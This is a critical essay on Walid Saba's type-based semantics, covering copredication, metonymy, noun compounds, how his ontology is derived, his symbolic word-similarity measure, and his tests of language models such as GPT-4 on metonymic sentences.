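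Saba gives no example with a number, but his formula extends easily to "there are three books, Fred picked up each of them, and each has a content that Fred mastered". This is rightly false of the single volume but wrongly true of the three copies, because all three can have the same content. Saba could add that the contents must differ, but that condition would not come from unifying types. Gotham raises a similar complaint against Asher's 2011 system, which allows duplicate copies on one reading and several volumes of books on another, but has no reading that requires the books to differ both physically and in content.

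Gotham (2016), in *Composing Criteria of Individuation in Copredication*, argues that standard assumptions cannot give many copredication sentences with number words the right truth conditions, because the predicates impose different standards for what counts as one thing. In Gotham's own theory, "book" applies to complex objects with a physical part and an informational part. Predicates carry these standards, and number words combine them.

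Saba's judgments are open to dispute. Liebesman and Magidor question whether sentences like "Granger memorized three yellow books" always require both three volumes and three texts. Sutton, in *Individuation criteria and copredication*, credits them with examples that do not require both, and looks for an explanation in context. If context is the explanation, Saba's formula may suit some occasions, but it gives the same truth conditions on all of them.

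### Who is cold?

If copredication and metonymy are the same phenomenon, a metonymic noun should also accept predicates of both types. "The omelet wants a beer and is cold" is a good test. COLD applies to physical things, so it can apply directly to the omelet, and only WANT requires adding a human to the interpretation. Saba's account therefore predicts that the customer wants a beer and the omelet is cold, just as Jon studied the content and bought the book.

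The sentence seems to mean instead that the customer is cold. Once the hearer has taken "the omelet" to refer to the customer, they keep that interpretation, and a waiter who wanted to report on the food would have to start again. "Jon bought and studied the book" does not force the hearer to choose a single interpretation of "the book" in this way.

Saba's 2008 remark about constrained relations may explain this. A book has its content for as long as it exists, while a customer is connected to an omelet only during a meal. Saba's rule treats the two relations alike, but dot types can reflect the difference, since a lexicon can list content under "book" and leave customers out of "omelet".

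Dot types do not fully explain copredication either, because it sometimes fails. Collins contrasts "The school is generally happy, but it's in a parlous state", which is acceptable, with "The school enjoyed the day out, but was demolished the next day", which sounds like a joke. Both sentences apply one predicate to the people and another to the building. Collins asks why coercion, if it is available, does not make the second sentence acceptable. The same question applies to Saba's salient relations.

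### Barcelona's team

Saba's complaint about Barcelona also applies to his own rule. Suppose that voting, losing a match and announcing a curfew are all things that humans do. Each verb then requires unifying city with human, and msr returns the same relation each time because its inputs are the same. If that relation is living in the city, then the residents both voted for independence and lost to Real Madrid. In *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, Saba uses a similar example where the club wins and the citizens celebrate, so one mention of the city has to lead to both groups.

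Saba needs separate types for teams and councils to find the team in the Barcelona example. His test for types might well provide them, since people can sensibly speak of a team's relegation but not of a council's. But Asher could adopt the same types, and Luo's types already include "team" and "council". The example therefore supports finer types but gives no reason to prefer Saba's way of combining them. Even with those types, "a team based in the city" does not identify the club that played Real Madrid, because Barcelona has several clubs.

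### Is copredication an illusion?

Collins rejects the assumption behind all these theories that copredications have coherent truth conditions. He compares them to "No head injury is too trivial to ignore". People take this to mean that we should never ignore a head injury, but it literally means that we should ignore them all, even the trivial ones. In his view, a copredication likewise requires a single thing to belong to incompatible kinds. Speakers don't notice because the sentence is grammatical and they easily find a related thought that makes sense. The sentence about the demolished school sounds odd because the day out separates the pupils from the building, which makes such a thought harder to find.

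Collins and Saba agree that hearers work out something about two objects, but disagree about whether that is what the sentence means. Collins requires that the words and syntax of a sentence fix its meaning in every use, and he argues that copredications cannot meet this standard. One of his examples is "Sam memorised and then burnt every book in the library". If the library has five copies of *War and Peace*, there are more books to burn than to memorise, so it seems impossible to say what "every book" covers.

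Saba's method can handle this sentence. The third case of the rule in *Compositional Semantics Grounded in Commonsense Metaphysics* always gives the new object the quantifier "some", which avoids the trouble that his other versions have with "every". The sentence then means that every volume in the library has some content, and that Sam memorised that content and burnt the volume. This reading is coherent, and it is true if Sam memorised *War and Peace* once and burnt all five copies.

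Collins could still ask what in the language permits the step from volume to content. If the types of the words determine that step in every use, as Saba holds, the interpretation meets Collins's standard. This is plausible for books but much less so for omelets, where the setting determines whether the person meant is eating the dish or cooking it. So Saba has a better answer to Collins if he gives up the claim that copredication and metonymy are one phenomenon.

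Cities are harder for Saba than books, because his rule requires each name to have a starting type. Collins argues that "Manchester" has none. "Manchester tends to vote Labour" could stay true if bulldozers flattened the buildings, and a sentence about a river running through Manchester could stay true if everyone died. Saba could make city a separate type, but he would still have to explain what kind of object a city is and how it relates to the land, the people and the institutions.

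### Brick houses and oil lamps

Nominal compounds, which Saba postponed in 2018 and 2020, also leave a relation unstated. In 2006, Saba suggested that a handful of templates, each for a pair of types, might account for all noun-noun combinations. He gave two:

- substance + artifact: {x :: artifact | (∃y :: substance)(MADEOF(x, y))}
- food substance + instrument: {x :: instrument | (∃y :: foodSubstance)(USEDFOR(x, y))}

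Under the template for substances, a brick house is a house made of brick, because brick is a substance and a house is an artifact. The template for food is more specific and covers bread knives, coffee mugs and cereal boxes. The instrument determines the exact use, such as cutting for a knife and holding for a mug. The 2007 conference paper repeats the template for substances and adds "book review" and "book proposal", noting that the book in a book proposal need not exist yet.

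"Sugar bowl" fits both templates if a bowl is an instrument. The more specific one should then apply, which correctly gives a bowl for sugar. "Dog house" fits neither, because a dog is not a substance. Saba explains it as a house made for a dog but provides no template for it. "Oil lamp" fits only the more general template, because lamp oil is a substance but not a food, and is therefore misread as a lamp made of oil.

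The linguist Judith Levi had proposed a broader list in 1978. As Nakov (2007), in *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set*, explains, she derived compounds from longer phrases by deleting one of nine predicates: CAUSE, HAVE, MAKE, USE, BE, IN, FOR, FROM and ABOUT. "Steam iron", for example, comes from USE and "horse doctor" from FOR. CAUSE, HAVE and MAKE work in both directions, so a silkworm makes silk but a snowball is made of snow. She treated compounds such as "dream analysis" separately, as nouns formed from verbs, and "book review" would belong with these. Going by her examples, all four test compounds have a place on her list:

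| Compound | Saba's templates | Levi's predicate |
|---|---|---|
| brick house | made of brick | MAKE |
| dog house | no template | FOR |
| sugar bowl | used for sugar | FOR |
| oil lamp | made of oil | USE |

Levi's list covers more, but it does not determine which predicate a given compound needs. It is also coarse, since "bug spray" and "pet spray" both come from FOR, although one kills bugs and the other helps pets. Nakov finds the predicates too abstract for computing, where "lives in" would be more useful than IN. Saba's templates are meant to select the predicate, which Levi's list does not do, so they can give wrong answers.

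In 2008, Saba connected compounds to the rest of his system by calling MADE-OF the most salient relation between an artifact and a substance. But his procedure for finding relations moves up the type hierarchy from only one of the two types. For *brick house*, it moves up from brick to substance but stays at house, so it never finds a relation that belongs to artifacts in general. If both types could move up, it would find MADE-OF for *brick house*, but also, wrongly, for *oil lamp*.

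Work by Barbara Rosario and colleagues (2002), which Nakov describes, gives better evidence for the general idea of templates. They sorted noun pairs from a million medical abstracts by where each noun falls in an existing hierarchy of medical terms. When the first noun named a body region and the second a part of the cardiovascular system, as in "limb vein" and "scalp arteries", the relation between the nouns was the same throughout. Pairs that combined a body region with a person were less uniform, since an eye patient, a chest physician and a skin donor are related to the body part in different ways. The researchers had to divide persons into narrower categories. They chose the levels of the hierarchy by hand and reported about 90% accuracy on new data.

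Saba's template for food also uses narrower types, but these do not always distinguish a compound's meanings. A bread knife is for cutting bread, whereas a bread bowl is usually a bowl made of bread, with soup in it. "Bread bowl" can also mean a bowl for serving bread, and the two meanings have the same pair of types.

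## Where the ontology is to come from

Saba's derivations all start from types that he himself assigned, such as human for whoever wants a beer and content for whatever somebody reads. But he wants researchers to discover the finished ontology rather than invent it through choices like these. In 2006 he argued that language should guide them because it is the best theory of commonsense knowledge we have.

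Saba counts Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project of writing commonsense knowledge into a computer by hand, among the invented ontologies. In 2006 he credited Cyc's builders with facing the need for such knowledge "head-on" while others avoided it. But by 2024 he thought that work of this kind had faltered because it imposed metaphysical theories from the top down, with no agreed principles to start from.

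For support he quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who advised in 1991 that we should find out how language works and let that settle metaphysical questions, rather than settle them first and build a theory of meaning on the answers. The advice counts against Cyc, but it is awkward for Saba too, because he cannot begin his translations until he has the types. In 2018 Saba conceded that the plan looks circular. He proposed to start with an almost trivial ontology, analyse sentences with it, and add types as the analysis requires them. This is reasonable as long as the evidence can correct a bad early choice.

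### Sommers's test

The evidence for the ontology is what people can sensibly say. Fred Sommers proposed in 1963 that two things belong to the same type if exactly the same predicates can sensibly be applied to both, whether truly or falsely. People can sensibly say the same things of old cats and black cats, so both belong to the type cat. People call apples, cakes and soup delicious, but "delicious Thursday" is absurd. In *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, Saba infers that apples, cakes and soup share a type, perhaps food.

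The test produces fewer types than Saba needs. "The dog is purring" is false, not absurd, and it is hard to think of anything that can sensibly be said of ravens but not of crows. In 2008 Saba defined two types as identical if the same predicates apply to them, which makes ravens and crows one type. But his solution to Hempel's paradox needs a type to which only ravens belong. In 2006 he also required every commonsense concept to have a verb or adjective of its own, and suggested that concepts without one belong to specialist knowledge. By that standard "raven" should probably be a predicate, like "teacher", and the paradox would return.

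### The procedure on three nouns

The 2023 procedure, which Saba first published in 2006, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of concepts C and a set of properties P.
2. For each pair, decide whether app(p, c) holds, that is, whether people can sensibly say p of c.
3. For each property p, collect the set C_p of all the concepts it applies to.
4. Work out the hierarchy from the subset relations between these sets.

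Saba's example has the concepts computer, car and couch:

| Property | Computer | Car | Couch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEMBLE | yes | yes | yes |
| RUN | yes | yes | no |
| ON/OFF | yes | yes | no |

This gives C_ASSEMBLE = {computer, car, couch} and C_RUN = C_ON/OFF = {computer, car}. The smaller set is a subset of the larger one, so computers and cars share a type below the one that covers all three. Saba suggests "machine" for the lower type and "artifact" for the upper one, with couches on a different branch.

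This may explain why the 2008 definition of a subtype is reversed. Moving down the hierarchy, sets of things shrink while sets of predicates grow. The procedure compares sets of things, and the 2008 definition compares sets of predicates but keeps the same direction of comparison.

In 2006 Saba claimed that the result must be a tree because every answer in step 2 is yes or no, but yes-or-no answers can also produce sets that overlap without either containing the other. WET applies to umbrellas and newspapers but not to law firms, while HIRE, in the sense of taking on staff, applies to law firms and newspapers but not to umbrellas. Newspapers belong to both sets and so have two parents. To keep the tree, someone has to split "newspaper" into two senses, one for the paper and one for the publisher.

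The 2006 version starts from distinct senses of nouns, verbs and adjectives. But anyone who separates the two senses of "newspaper" has already decided that papers and publishers are different types of thing, which the procedure was supposed to determine.

Saba made the judgments for the 2006 paper by hand. He considered about 1,000 adjectives and verbs and about 1,000 nouns, or about a million possible pairs, and published a fragment of the resulting hierarchy. He assumed that the judgments are uncontroversial and that a five-year-old could answer questions like "Does it make sense to say 'smart elephant'?", but he reported no experiment with children. His own judgments changed between 2006, when he applied OLD to physical things, and 2008, when he applied it to all entities, including abstract ones.

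### Newspapers that fire people

Ordinary usage already contains the metonymy that the ontology is supposed to resolve. It is sensible to say "My newspaper fired its editor", so app(FIRE, newspaper) should hold. But then the sentence contains no type clash, and the unification rule does not introduce a publisher. Saba gets the clash only if he excludes such sentences from the evidence, on the ground that a newspaper is really a physical object.

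How often people say a sentence might help with "The omelet wants a beer", which is rarely said outside a restaurant, but it does not help with sentences about newspapers firing people or cities voting, because those are common.

The problem shows up in Saba's own results. *A Note on Ontology and Ordinary Language* (2007) defines READ as a relation between humans and content, so "read" clashes with "book" and the unification rule brings in the book's content. In 2024, Saba illustrated the discovery method with books and cars and arrived at READ(person, book), which produces no clash when Jon reads a book. The new entry is closer to how English speakers talk, but Saba's account of copredication needs the 2007 entry.

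### GPT-4 as informant

In 2006 Saba planned to automate the judgments with a large corpus. By 2023 he was asking GPT-4 for 25 plausible words to fill a blank in a sentence. *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs* lists the verbs GPT-4 gave for things people do to cars, computers and couches. The lists for cars and computers share twelve verbs, but only "assemble" appears on all three lists, which fits Saba's hierarchy well.

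However, the procedure also requires knowing what people cannot sensibly say, which a list of 25 plausible verbs does not show. "Design" and "build" are missing from the list for couches, and "purchase", "sell" and "clean" are missing from the other two. If a verb's absence meant that it could not sensibly be used, people could design a car but not a couch, and clean a couch but not a car. None of the lists includes "run" or "off", which Saba uses to separate couches from machines. A corpus would have the same gap, since many sensible phrases never occur in it.

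Saba finds it ironic to rely on GPT-4, since he denies that language models have commonsense knowledge. He explains that they are good at predicting a missing word. That may be enough for the "yes" answers. But in the same paper he reports that language models failed to reject "The room needs an articulate corner table". He can use them for the "no" answers only if they can tell that this is absurd, and in that case they have some of the knowledge he says they lack.

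### From "is" to primitive relations

Once he has the judgments, Saba rewrites them in terms of a few relations that he considers primitive. For "Mary is wise", he first turns the adjective into a noun, "wisdom", which names an object of type property. He then asks what "is" stands for, and concludes that Mary *has* this property. The same question gives different answers for other sentences:

| Sentence | Relation |
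|---|---|
| Mary is wise | hasProp(Mary, wisdom) |
| Carlos is ill | inState(Carlos, illness) |
| Sara is running | agentOf(Sara, running) |
| Sara is greeted | objectOf(Sara, greeting) |
| Dan is 69 years old | hasValue(Dan's age, 69 years) |

The expression app(HUNGRY, living) records only that people can sensibly call living things hungry, while inState(hunger, living) also records that hunger is a state.

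In 2008, Saba applied these distinctions to an example he credits to the linguist Barbara Partee. "The temperature is 90" and "The temperature is rising" do not together imply "90 is rising". They would if "is 90" meant "is identical to 90", because we could then replace "the temperature" with "90". In Saba's analysis, the temperature *has* a measure whose value is 90 and *goes through* a process of rising. Neither relation is identity, so we cannot make the replacement. This solution avoids the intensional logic that others have used for the puzzle.

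It is less clear how to choose the relation in general. In Saba's 2023 table, Sara is the agent of a running in "Sara is running", but Sheba is a participant in a running in "Sheba is running". He labels Sheba's running an event but gives no rule for deciding whether a running is an event or an activity.

Saba calls the relations language-agnostic, apparently because they connect things rather than words. Mary's relation to wisdom, for example, would be the same in any language. But his examples and prompts are all in English, and he reports no test in any other language.

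Spanish would make a good test. Spanish speakers use one verb for "is" in "Mary is wise" (*ser*) and another in "Carlos is ill" (*estar*), which matches Saba's distinction between properties and states. But for "Carlos is hungry", they usually say that Carlos *has* hunger. Anyone who looked for primitive relations in the Spanish verbs for "is" would therefore probably miss hunger, Saba's own example of a state.

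The relations did not all come from studying usage, either. In 2024 Saba cited the philosopher Barry Smith's *Against Fantology* (2005) for them. He had discussed the same essay in 2007, claiming that his types solved Smith's problem "without introducing ad-hoc relations to the formalism". He has since made such relations the basis of word meaning, and he took them from a philosopher's theory of what exists, which is close to the top-down method he rejects.

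### How similar are a book and a publication?

Saba uses the primitive relations as dimensions of meaning. Along each dimension a word has a set of entries with weights, which indicate how typical the entry is. In his 2023 example, "book" has popularity at 0.75 and controversy at 0.73 along hasProp, and "publication" has 0.72 and 0.71. For each shared entry, he subtracts the difference between the weights from 1, and then he averages:

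- popularity: 1 − |0.75 − 0.72| = 0.97
- controversy: 1 − |0.73 − 0.71| = 0.98
- similarity along hasProp: (0.97 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.975

The overall similarity of two words is their average similarity across all dimensions. Saba prefers this method to the usual word embeddings, which represent words as long lists of numbers, because anyone can check why two words count as similar.

The measure has a serious flaw: it compares only the entries that two words share and leaves out the rest. In Saba's 2024 examples, the things people do to cars include driving (0.9), repairing (0.8) and buying (0.8), and the things they do to books include reading (0.9), writing (0.8), buying (0.8) and selling (0.8). The only shared entry is buying, which has the same weight in both lists, so cars and books get a perfect similarity score of 1, higher than the score for books and publications.

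The 2024 paper replaces the measure with standard ones that avoid the problem. One, weighted Jaccard similarity, divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones and counts a missing entry as zero. For the same entries, cars and books score 0.16 (0.8/5.0), while books and publications score about 0.97 (1.43/1.48).

The weights look doubtful. All sixteen that Saba gives for "automobile" and "car" are 0.93, and "clever" appears twice in the list for "lad", at 0.91 and 0.86. He does not explain how he obtained the weights.

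In the introduction to the 2024 paper, Saba promises to show that his symbolic embeddings do better than current ones on a well-known word-similarity benchmark. In the body he says only that he is experimenting with such benchmarks, including WordSim353, and gives no scores. He does not seem to have posted a later version with scores.

WordSim353 may not be the best benchmark for Saba's method. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) explains that it mixes similarity with relatedness, whereas SimLex-999 separates similar pairs such as "car" and "automobile" from related ones such as "car" and "road". People talk about driving and repairing cars but say rather different things about roads, so Saba's method should distinguish the two, which would help its score on SimLex-999.

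### Saba's tests of language models

Saba's case for a symbolic alternative rests partly on showing that language models misunderstand the phenomena his types are meant to explain. These are some of his 2023 examples:

| Sentence | The model's answer | Saba's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary gave a very informed talk | "informed" modifies "talk" | Mary was informed |
| The city of Barcelona celebrated after it won over Real Madrid | Barcelona is a geographic location | the citizens celebrated and the club won |
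| The loud omelet wants another beer | the sentence seems to contain an error | the loud person eating the omelet wants a beer |

In a shorter paper from August 2023, Saba names GPT-4 as the model that gave the answer about the talk. For the May 2024 paper, he tried several models on "I threw away the newspaper I was reading because they fired my favorite columnist". All of them failed to separate the newspaper, its content and the editorial board, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, which did best in his experiments. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (Saba, July 2024) adds more cases, such as one where the model took "friendly" in a phrase about a taxi to describe the vehicle instead of the driver.

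Some of these failures are convincing. Almost anyone in a diner would understand the remark about the omelet. In another 2023 test, the model accepted "the wet newspaper that fell down off the table" as a replacement for "my favorite newspaper", which produced a sentence in which the wet newspaper had fired its editor.

The "informed talk" is a much weaker case. Saba asked what "informed" modifies, and grammatically it modifies "talk". He objects that a talk cannot be informed, but people speak of informed decisions and informed debate, so by his own test of what people can sensibly say, INFORMED should apply to talks as well. The same goes for "thoughtful gift" and "brilliant acquisition", where he also marks the model wrong for applying the adjective to the noun next to it.

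One of Saba's July 2024 verdicts counts against his own system. Given a description of Sara as an experienced and talented dancer, the model concluded that she is experienced. Saba calls this a mistake because, if Sara is also a teacher, it would follow that she is an experienced teacher. But his own translation of "Olga is an experienced dancer" contains EXPERIENCED(Olga), so if Olga teaches, it would follow that she is an experienced teacher too.

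Saba chose the sentences and judged the answers himself. He did not put the questions to a comparison group of people, but appeals instead to what "all competent speakers" would infer. He noted in 2023 that the same prompt can produce slightly different answers, but he does not report how often each failure occurred. The tests show that some models of 2023 and 2024 made certain mistakes, but not whether people would have done better.

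They are also too few and too old to support his prediction that language models will always fail in such contexts, "regardless of scale". He does have a general argument for one kind of context, which is that neural networks handle only numerical values and so cannot capture the difference in meaning between two expressions for the same thing, such as "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain". But that argument does not cover the omelet example, where he says instead that the model lacks information about how people and food are usually related. Testing the prediction would require giving the same sentences to the much stronger models of 2026 and to human readers.
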